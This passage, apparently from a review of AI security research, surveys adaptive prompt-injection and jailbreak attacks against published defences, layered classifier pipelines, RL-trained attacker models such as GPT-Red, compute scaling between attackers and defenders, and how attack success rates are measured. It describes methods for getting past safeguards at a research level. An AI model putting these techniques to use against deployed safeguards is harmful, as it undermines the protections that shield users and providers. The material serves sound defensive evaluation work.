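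Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for gradient-based attacks, and in every case tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues also ran the attacks without any defence, which provides a baseline for the search results. They used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as answering email with simulated tools. The "template" is the benchmark's own fixed injection. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed when not under attack.

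| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
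| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. In the cases where the attack succeeded, PIGuard also raised the median number of queries to the first success from 13 to 46, a difference few attackers would notice. GPT-5 Mini resisted better than Gemini under every defence. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't try one. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the extra budget would probably have to go into new searches rather than longer ones.

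As a group, people did better than the program. On the 29 cases that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the program succeeded on 69%. Much of that lead comes from comparing the pooled results of many participants with a single run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29 cases, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

The competition also shows that a defence can be broken and still slow attackers down. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Such a drop wasn't typical, and with PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A detector can hardly have helped the attackers, so those behind the two groups of submissions must have differed in skill or persistence.

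### Layered pipelines

Developers can combine several safeguards so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline by adding an input classifier and an output classifier to an open 14-billion-parameter model. They set the classifiers strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which they say is too many for most real products.

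PAP, an established attack that rephrases a request using persuasion techniques, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% with 40 attempts per goal. The goals came from ClearHarm, a list of requests with no plausible innocent use. McKenzie and colleagues then built an attack for this kind of pipeline. This attack, which finds a way past each component separately and combines the results, had an ASR of 71%.

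The 71% comes from the best of four combinations run in full, and results varied a good deal between them. The attacker could also see which component had blocked each request. Development took 507 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. If every search ran its full length, there were about 51,000 steps, each tested on 16 requests, for a total of more than 800,000 queries. PAP's budget of 40 attempts per goal is tiny by comparison. Nobody knows what PAP would have achieved with 800,000 queries, though its score of zero suggests that it would have been slow.

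To represent an attacker who can't practise on the target, McKenzie and colleagues also developed a version of the attack on a substitute pipeline of their own and then used it on the original. It had an ASR of 33% after 15 hours of computing. To save time, however, they chose which attacks to use by checking them against the target's individual classifiers, so 33% is probably somewhat high for an attacker without that access. They also expect this version to fail against a classifier that reads the answer while the model is still writing it.

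### What the gap measures

Let R(m, k, b) be the ASR of an attacker who uses method m, has knowledge k of the defence and spends budget b. The gap that these papers report is

R(m₁, k₁, b₁) − R(m₀, k₀, b₀),

in which everything may change at once. The adaptation gain keeps k and b the same and changes only whether the attacker revises. Neither quantity is a security claim, which is that R(m, k, b) stays below some limit for every method, level of knowledge and budget that the threat model allows.

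Most of the reported gap on Gemini must come from the template being a weak attack, because the gap is almost the same with and without a defence. The first row of the table shows that, with no defence, the ASR rose from 30% with the template to 100% with the search. With Spotlighting, it rose from 28% to 99%. Treating the gap as the effect of adapting to a defence would therefore be misleading. GPT-5 Mini is a more extreme case. The template never worked on it, so even a defence that did nothing would have had an ASR of 0% against the template.

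MELON comes closest to breaking down the gap by cause. On Llama 3.3 70B, the template succeeded in 23% of cases. The search succeeded in 76% without information about the defence and 95% with full details of its design. Knowledge of the defence therefore accounts for 19 of the 72 points. The other 53 come from a better starting attack, up to 800 tries and the effect of revising, whose separate contributions can't be determined from the data. Knowledge can't have been essential in the competition either, since the participants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

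Other studies change even more between the fixed and adaptive tests. He, Wang and colleagues tested defences on a 4-billion-parameter model and report that the highest ASR against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. That selection alone could raise the adaptive figure.

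An adaptive attack is not necessarily stronger than a fixed one. Ma and colleagues require their program to produce an injection that differs from all those it started with. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the program's injections succeeded about 52% of the time, compared with about 60% for the template.

The people who broke these defences can reasonably reply that it doesn't matter whether an attack succeeded through knowledge, effort or method. A security claim covers every attack within the threat model, so one successful attack refutes it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. Real attackers also won't limit themselves to the fixed budgets that a controlled comparison requires. Nasr and colleagues add that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at best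 show that a serious attempt to break it failed.

This reply is right about whether a defence works as claimed, but knowing why adaptive attacks do better matters for deciding what to do next. If attackers mostly benefit from extra attempts, a provider can limit queries. If they benefit from seeing which component refused, the provider can make all refusals look alike, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend. If the original test used a weak attack, neither measure addresses the problem. The 71% and the 96% are evidence that particular defences fail, not estimates of how much adaptation adds.

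### What a defence paper should report

A claim of robustness needs a threat model that includes a budget, and at least one attack designed for the defence. Tramèr and colleagues suggest also describing the attacks that failed, so that readers can see what the testers didn't think of. Testers should also run every attack on the undefended model. Ma and colleagues found that the template succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a near-zero score for that template on that model is not evidence that a defence works.

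Evaluations should report, as their main result, the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any attack reached, including fixed attacks, along with the number of attempts. The choice of attack makes a large difference even at the same budget. Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, while the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded 18% of the time with the same number of trials. Evaluations should also report the share of ordinary tasks that the system still completes, since a filter that blocks everything has an ASR of zero.

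Some results are signs of a broken attack rather than a strong defence. Examples are an attacker doing worse with full access to the model than without it, a larger budget lowering the success rate, and random guessing finding attacks that a directed search misses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed checks like these for image classifiers, and the same checks apply to AI safeguards with little change.

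The attacker model should also be up to date. *DoubtProbe* (2026) tested its jailbreak defence against three adaptive attacks, which is more than many defences get. However, one of them, PAIR, used Vicuna-13B, a model from 2023, as the attacker. A low attack success rate in that test is weak evidence that the defence would stop attackers using 2026 models.

To measure how much adaptation itself contributed, authors also need a budget-matched control, though they don't need one to show that their defence is secure.

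### Defences that held in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, injections that people had written in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, even without extra defences. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) then attacked several models with teams of AI agents that shared notes. Some injections worked on even the most robust models, and every model was much less resistant when the attacking agents were more capable. The low success rate of the competition injections therefore didn't show that the models could resist new attacks. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so models couldn't block the attacks by detecting harm, and the results may not apply to harmful goals.

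Two new defences that rely on training did well in their developers' own adaptive tests. He, Wang and colleagues use a varied set of generated attacks to train an agent to check each action against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks reached a 10% success rate. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik's defence, described in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), removes suspicious sentences after comparing them with the request and the surrounding text. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the template attack had a success rate of 0% and the adaptive attack 8%. The agent completed 58% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 66% without it.

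The defences that did best in Ma and colleagues' tests restrict what the agent can do, so they depend less on recognising the injection. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from and stop untrusted text from controlling a sensitive action, and Progent limits which tools the agent may use. ROPE and Progent kept the ASR at or below 11% for every type of request, and each lowered the completion of ordinary tasks by at most 7 points. CaMeL was the most effective overall but lowered ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL out of their study because it plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, so most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. They note that this design suits only some tasks.

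These tests were much less demanding than the ones that broke the earlier twelve defences. Ma and colleagues' attacker made six revisions for each goal, compared with up to 800 queries in the earlier tests, and had information only about the general types of defence in use. Liu and colleagues used the same attack program. Xinhang Ma and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik also worked on the benchmark, ROPE and the sentence filter, so a test by outsiders would carry more weight. CaMeL's resistance is easier to believe because it comes largely from its design rather than from an attacker's failure to break it.

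*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the longest test, in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A simpler defence, a filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 0.02%, but they evolved from one another, which makes them weaker evidence. Secrets are also easier to filter than dangerous advice, because a developer knows exactly which secrets to look for but nobody can list in advance every form that dangerous advice might take.

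## Does more compute favour the attacker or the defender?

The adaptive attacks that broke published defences used far more compute than the tests those defences had passed, but developers can use more too. Each side can use extra compute in two main ways, which differ in how often the computation has to be repeated.

| Where the compute goes | What it buys | How often someone pays |
|---|---|---|
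| Attacker search | More attempts or more optimisation steps | For every goal |
| Attacker capability and training | Better attempts | Once, then reused on many goals and targets |
| Defender training | A model that resists more attacks | Once for each version of the model |
| Defender reasoning | A more careful response | On every request, including harmless ones |

How often each side spends compute can matter more than how much it spends each time. A defensive training run that takes as much compute as a thousand attacks is a poor use of compute against ten attackers but a good one against a million.

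### The capability gap

More search against an unchanged target raises success along the curves already described. A better attacker model raises success without extra attempts, but the targets are also improving. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured both effects on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models, so none would refuse to write attacks, and had them run PAIR, TAP and two other established methods against 29 targets. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals, and they kept the best method's result for each pair. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

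An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break. The decline was gradual up to the score of the strongest attacker, about 62%, and steep beyond it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore model success as a function of the gap between the two scores. They first put each score x on the scale

logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)],

which stretches out differences near 0 and 1. The capability gap δ is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the model is

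logit(ASR) = kδ + b, or equivalently ASR = 1 / (1 + e^(−(kδ + b))).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The median fit across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

The researchers use this fit to forecast how human red-teamers will do, assuming they score 89.8%. Their predicted success rate is 89% against a target that scores 62%, 64% against one that scores 80%, 31% against one that matches the human score and 11% against one that scores 95%. People would thus become less useful for testing new models as those models' scores rise. The fit also implies that models already in use will become easier to attack, because their scores stay fixed while attackers' scores rise. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

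The curve fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, also predicted attack success against closed models from OpenAI and Google. The closed models all scored higher than every attacker, so this result tests only the lower part of the curve. Four early Llama models did not follow the curve and resisted attackers much more capable than themselves, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. More capable models also tend to be newer and to have had more safety work, so we can't tell from the data how much of a target's resistance comes from capability itself.

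The study is also limited by its budget of 25 attempts. It doesn't show how many extra attempts would make up for a less capable attacker, which an attacker would need to know to choose between a better model and a longer search. It does suggest that attackers would gain little by spending money on a better judge. A stronger judge helped PAIR pick its single best prompt more reliably, but hardly changed the share of goals for which at least one of the 25 prompts worked.

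Panfilov and colleagues also warn that a general test score may not reflect what specialised training adds. If someone can train a weak model into a strong attacker, the gap in MMLU-Pro scores will understate the danger.

### Training an attacker against many defenders

OpenAI has since trained such an attacker, GPT-Red, though it started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model used, and they describe the run as the largest documented for safety.

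In each round, the training program picks a task, a defending model and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outsider. GPT-Red may edit one piece of untrusted material that the defender will read, such as a search result. The program rejects any edit that breaks the rules about what a real attacker could change. The defender then continues its task. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack works, and the defender receives one for resisting and finishing the task. Both models learn from the result.

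The defenders in this procedure improve during training, so earlier attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared this with an attacker that never learns. The defender became robust fastest, and ended up most robust, when the attacker learned too. An attacker that trained against an unchanging defender became good at breaking that defender but did worse against other defenders.

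The comparison with people used the 2025 competition scenarios mentioned earlier, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had a much higher average success rate than the human competitors. Wallace and colleagues add that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries. The two sides also had different query budgets, because the human attacks came from the competition itself.

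The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is more informative about training, because one model started as a copy of the other. GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of calls to the target. In another test, both models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Training can therefore produce a gain that would probably not show up in a general capability score, as Panfilov and colleagues feared.

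This gain went to the defender as well, because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results were:

- GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts on the competition scenarios, and its success had fallen steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards.
- Every human attack in the competition's dataset failed.
- On attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, resistance was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained against attackers of this kind.
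- On attacks and whole areas of work that the developers had kept out of training, resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

The first figure is an average over attempts. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success in every scenario, 25 independent attempts would break 64% of the scenarios, though the true share would be lower if some scenarios were harder than others. The human attacks are a fixed list written for earlier models, so their failure doesn't show what the same people would achieve against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had also learned from GPT-Red, the attacker used to test it. A harder test would be to continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6, since real attackers also adapt after a model is released.

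Large training runs for attacker models may help developers more than outsiders. A developer can run the attacker on a model before anyone else has access, with richer feedback than outsiders get, and use each successful attack as training data. An outsider has to pay for a comparable attacker, and the next version of the target may already have learned to resist its attacks.

### Attackers that narrow as they learn

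Reinforcement learning can make an attacker more successful by making it repeat similar attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this in three runs, each with 24 updates to a 14-billion-parameter attacker and 12 updates to a much smaller defender. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of attacks written for the same goal.

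By the end of training, the attackers had lost 37%, 39% and 37% of the original spread of their attacks, while their success rate on the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that framed a request as fiction or a hypothetical made up none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes, but 63% of the successes late in training.

Part of the measured loss arose because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, so the published intervals are somewhat too narrow.

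*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up by the same author, examines why the attacker's attacks become less varied. They narrowed even against a defender that never changed, so the cause may not be that an improving defender blocks most kinds of attack and leaves only a few that work. The narrowing also came sooner against the fixed defender. After 12 updates, that attacker had lost 50% of its spread, compared with 11% for an attacker whose defender kept learning. After 24 updates, the losses were 48% and 45%. Each setup was run only once, and the two runs had already diverged before the first defender update, so the early difference may be partly due to chance.

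The reward is the more likely cause, because it depended only on success, not variety. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. New attacks that resembled earlier successes also worked more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points. An attacker that learns to copy its successes will therefore try an increasingly narrow range of attacks. By the end of the run with a learning defender, more than four-fifths of the attacks began with the same four words.

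Narrowing can distort a scaling curve because it can raise success on the first attempt while lowering success over many attempts. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and for each goal exactly one kind works, and it works every time. An attacker who picks a kind at random has an ASR@1 of 10%, an ASR@10 of 65% and an ASR@50 of over 99%. If training teaches the attacker to use only the most useful kind, which works on 40% of the goals, its ASR@1 rises to 40% but doesn't improve with more attempts. A tester who compared the two on one attempt would conclude that training had quadrupled the attacker's strength, even though the untrained attacker does better from the fifth attempt on.

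Tava's experiments couldn't reveal such a ceiling. All three trained attackers succeeded on all 26 test goals within eight attempts, so a more varied attacker couldn't have succeeded on more. The test would need a harder target or harder goals.

A narrow attacker also makes defences look better than they are, because a defender trained and tested against one kind of attack can do well without resisting any other. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adding many defenders with different weaknesses made it adapt to each one. One early version of the attacker found attacks for nine defenders, and many of these attacks failed against the others. This is evidence that attacks varied between targets, but Tava measured variety among attacks with the same goal, which could still shrink.

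### Two curves and a race

To find out who gains when both sides spend more, a tester has to vary both budgets on the same models. Let D be the compute a developer spends on adversarial training. Let A be the compute an attacker then needs to reach some fixed success rate. If the plot of A against D on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope s, then

A = c × D^s,

where c sets the height of the line. Doubling D multiplies A by 2^s. At a slope of 1, an attacker has to double their compute whenever the developer does, and neither side gains. At a slope of 0.5, doubling D raises A by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubles their compute succeeds more often than before. A slope above 1 favours the defender.

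In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned open language models of 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam email. An attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify a text that the model had previously classified correctly. The main attack, a gradient search called GCG, added ten tokens to the end of each text.

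In each round of adversarial training, researchers attacked 200 training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it under 5%. But success always rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. On the spam task, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. This held at every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute on a given model.

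The slope doesn't account for how often each side spends compute. In the same experiments, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each text succeeded about half the time. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute cut this to under 10%. The training took about as much compute as attacking ten texts, but it protected every text the model would read.

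Suppose the slope is 0.5, a thousand attackers each want to change the classification of one text, and the developer raises the training budget from the equivalent of ten attacks to that of a thousand. Each attack then takes ten times as much compute. If one unit is the compute for one original attack, the developer uses 990 more units, while the attackers together need 9,000 more. The slope favours the attackers because their compute rises by a smaller factor than the developer's, but the developer may still be happy with the result. The conclusion would be different if one successful attack could do enormous damage, or if the attackers could share a universal jailbreak.

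### What larger models change

Increasing size alone did not reliably make the classifiers more robust. Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. The effect of size was more consistent with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and so fewer examples, to become equally robust, but they used more compute in total because each round took much more. Increasing model size also shifted the lines in the plot of A against D in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues conclude that the defender could eventually have the advantage if this shift continues.

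Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put a number on the trend by reanalysing their published data, with the method and decision rule registered in advance. The main analysis covers the spam task and eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It asks how much adversarial training each model needs before 128 steps of GCG succeed at most 10% of the time. If N is the number of parameters, the answer grows as

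N^0.60,

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78, or 0.30 to 0.89 after allowing for the study's eight separate analyses.

The largest of these models has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest. An exponent of 0.60 implies that it needs about 33 times as much compute for adversarial training. All the models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grew in direct proportion to the parameter count N. Adversarial training compute as a share of pretraining compute therefore falls as N^(−0.40), from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This is consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models take more compute to defend, because the absolute amount still rises.

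Canale's exponent gives a second slope, which applies when the developer moves to a larger model. Each step of GCG takes compute roughly in proportion to the target's size, N, so the attack compute for 128 steps, A, grows as N, while the defence compute, D, grows as N^0.60. At a constant success rate, A then grows as about D^1.67 (1/0.60 ≈ 1.67). This slope is above 1, whereas the slope for a developer who keeps training the same model is below 1. Both come from the same experiments, so a claim that compute favours one side is incomplete unless it specifies how the developer uses the compute.

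The second slope also depends on measuring attacks in FLOPs. Measured in steps, the attack stays at 128 for every model size, while the developer's compute rises 33-fold. The result is therefore less reassuring for a provider worried about people typing into a chatbot, since they don't pay for the extra compute that a larger model uses.

The exponent is provisional for several reasons. It rests on two training runs per size, and it isn't independent confirmation because Howe and colleagues produced all the data. The training procedure also changed with model size. The smallest models went through 60 rounds, in which the attacks grew stronger slowly, and the largest went through five. This probably overstated the compute needed to defend small models, which would lower the exponent. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared one procedure, the estimate is 0.25 with an interval from −0.37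 to 0.87, which is too wide to support a conclusion. There is also weak evidence that the exponent rises with model size.

On three other tasks, the exponents were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49. The training method mattered more than the task. Models trained only on random additions to the text did not reach the 10% target against GCG at any size, so that method has no exponent to measure.

### Reasoning before answering

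Developers can also use more compute after release by letting the model reason for longer before it responds. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested this on the OpenAI reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against the attacks.

Many of the researchers' tasks had one correct answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. The attacker could fill the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour, revise the text over up to 25 attempts, or optimise it using the model's weights. More attacker effort raised the attack's success rate, but for most fixed levels of effort, that rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers saw the same pattern when they planted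 instructions in a web page that the model had to read.

Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without knowing which level they faced. They had to find 20 prompts at each level that drew out forbidden content, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
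|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Finding an attack took twice as much work at the highest level as at the lowest, but the red-teamers still succeeded. The three middle levels were about equally hard. Because the levels are settings rather than amounts of compute, the table doesn't show how much compute the extra protection takes.

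Extra reasoning by the target model did little when the rule was unclear, because reasoning helps a model apply a rule but doesn't settle what a vague rule forbids. An attacker model that rewrote harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however much the target reasoned. The rewrite often removed the sign of bad intent, so the target's policy allowed an answer, but the judge still counted that answer as useful for the original purpose. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the policy.

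The other exceptions concern how long the model reasons. On some tasks, attacks succeeded more often when the model reasoned a little than when it barely reasoned at all, because it needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Attackers could also persuade the model to think less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. Developers can watch for this by flagging unusually short reasoning. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

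*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models, forcing them to reason for 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35%, and protected a secret about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Longer reasoning made no clear difference on plainly harmful requests. These gains required up to 160 times as much reasoning on every request. The attacks came from fixed datasets, so an attacker who revised their attempts might undo some of the improvement.

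The benefit also depends on hiding the reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained the secret or the forbidden material, even if the final answer didn't. Every extra token is another chance of a leak, so the risk grows with the length of the reasoning, as it does with repeated attempts. One 14-billion-parameter model kept injected instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. This matters more for secrets, which have leaked once they appear in visible reasoning, than for injected instructions, which a model may discuss and still refuse to follow. Even when the reasoning is hidden, a model that uses tools while it reasons can do damage before it answers.

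Training and reasoning seem to work better together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning consistently added more protection to models that were already more robust, for instance after adversarial training. It suggests that a model can reason its way through an attack more easily if the parts of that attack resemble something in its training data. A developer with a weak model may therefore get little from longer reasoning until it has improved the training, and an experiment that varies only one of the two can't establish how much either helps.

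### From spam filters to deployed systems

Only Howe and colleagues have measured both curves, mainly on small classifiers. Small classifiers are a good place to start because a program can check their mistakes without relying on a judge's opinion, and training dozens of them is affordable. Some deployed safeguards are also classifiers, including the filters that read requests and answers. But GCG needs access to a model's weights, which an attacker usually doesn't have for a commercial filter.

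A chatbot is harder to defend than a spam filter because an attacker can ask for the same thing in many ways. Howe and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they moved the added tokens. Classifiers trained against tokens at the end of a text stayed fairly robust when the tokens came slightly earlier, especially the larger classifiers, but the protection didn't carry over reliably to tokens at the beginning at any classifier size. Moving ten tokens is a small change compared with inventing a new kind of jailbreak, so the compute needed to resist one attack method is a poor predictor of the compute needed to resist whatever attackers try next.

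The classifiers also lost little or no accuracy on ordinary texts as they became robust. But an assistant trained to refuse more attacks may also start refusing harmless requests, which limits how far its developer can push the training. Developers of deployed systems can also add filters, bans and restrictions on what an agent may do, none of which appear in a plot of attack compute against adversarial training.

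GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 are much closer to real use, and they show that adversarial training still brings large gains at that scale. But Wallace and colleagues didn't publish how much compute an attacker needs to reach a fixed success rate after different amounts of defensive training, so it's impossible to calculate either slope for a model of that size.

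## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Adaptation gains, attack rankings and the slopes of scaling curves all come from comparing attack success rates (ASRs). These comparisons are sound only if the rates measure the same quantity. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates often don't.

They start with the example of a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. The researchers want to know the three-year survival rate among all such patients, including future ones. That rate is the estimand, and 65% is an estimate of it for the new drug. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be unfair however many patients they studied, because the estimands would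 differ.

The estimand behind an ASR, meaning the quantity it is supposed to estimate, depends on what counts as a success, which goals attackers might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. In practice, testers use a judge to approximate the definition of success and a benchmark to approximate the full range of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two requirements for comparing ASRs. The two estimands must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the tests must really measure them (measurement validity). Precision isn't enough, because a tester could define a harmful response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without learning anything about safety.

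### The best of 392 responses against one

One of their examples is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B Chat. The model is long out of date and matters here only for what the comparison shows about method. Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and alters the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They reported an ASR of 89% for this attack, against 31% for GCG, the gradient search.

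For their own attack, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The 89% therefore measures, roughly, how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and drew a single response to the final prompt. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so we can't tell from the two figures which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its search succeeds.

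They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe, by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with randomness.

Randomness in the model's responses changes how the chance of success varies among requests. With little randomness, the model gives nearly the same response every time, so a request succeeds almost always or almost never, and repeating it adds little. With more randomness, some of the reliable successes become less reliable, and some requests that almost never succeeded gain a small chance. The average success rate for a single response hardly changes, but repeated attempts now succeed on more requests.

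### Repeating the plain request

Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per request, but sent each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most of the others. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times with highly random sampling, 83% succeeded at least once.

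The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. The 83% may also be too high, because very random sampling settings tend to produce garbled text that a judge can mistake for a success, and 50 responses give it many chances to make that mistake. An attack that gets 50 attempts should still have to beat 50 attempts with the plain request. Best-of-N with random changes to the text is an even harder baseline.

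Simply repeating a request works much less well against some models. Hughes and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o imply that 500 repetitions succeeded on only about 2.5% of the goals. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI sent each of 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. A jailbreak that reliably works on those requests must do much more than repeat them.

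### Rules for combining attempts

A tester can combine attempts into a single rate in several ways. Suppose a tester tries three templates on ten goals. Template A works on goals 1 to 4, template B on goals 3 to 6, and template C on goal 7.

| Rule | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | Share of all 30 attempts that succeed | 30% |
| Best single template | Share of goals that the most successful template breaks | 40% |
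| Any template | Share of goals that at least one template breaks | 70% |

The last figure suits an attacker who can try every template, and the second suits one who wants a single template to share. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" to mean success with any template, while the GPTFuzzer paper uses it to mean success with the best single template. A tester may choose that best template on the same goals that produce the final score, which favors templates that succeeded by luck, or on separate goals.

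The choice of goals can also make two rates incomparable. Testers often compare ASRs across subjects and conclude that a model is weaker on one of them, but nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A list might contain crude requests about one subject and subtle ones about another. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a fivefold difference in cost between attacks on cybercrime and harassment goals, which could partly reflect how people wrote those goals. The comparison would make more sense if both sets were samples of what users ask.

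### Judge errors

Even with matching estimands, the judge can make equally safe systems look different. Let a be the true success rate, TPR the judge's true-positive rate (the share of real successes that it recognises) and FPR its false-positive rate (the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes). With one response per goal,

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

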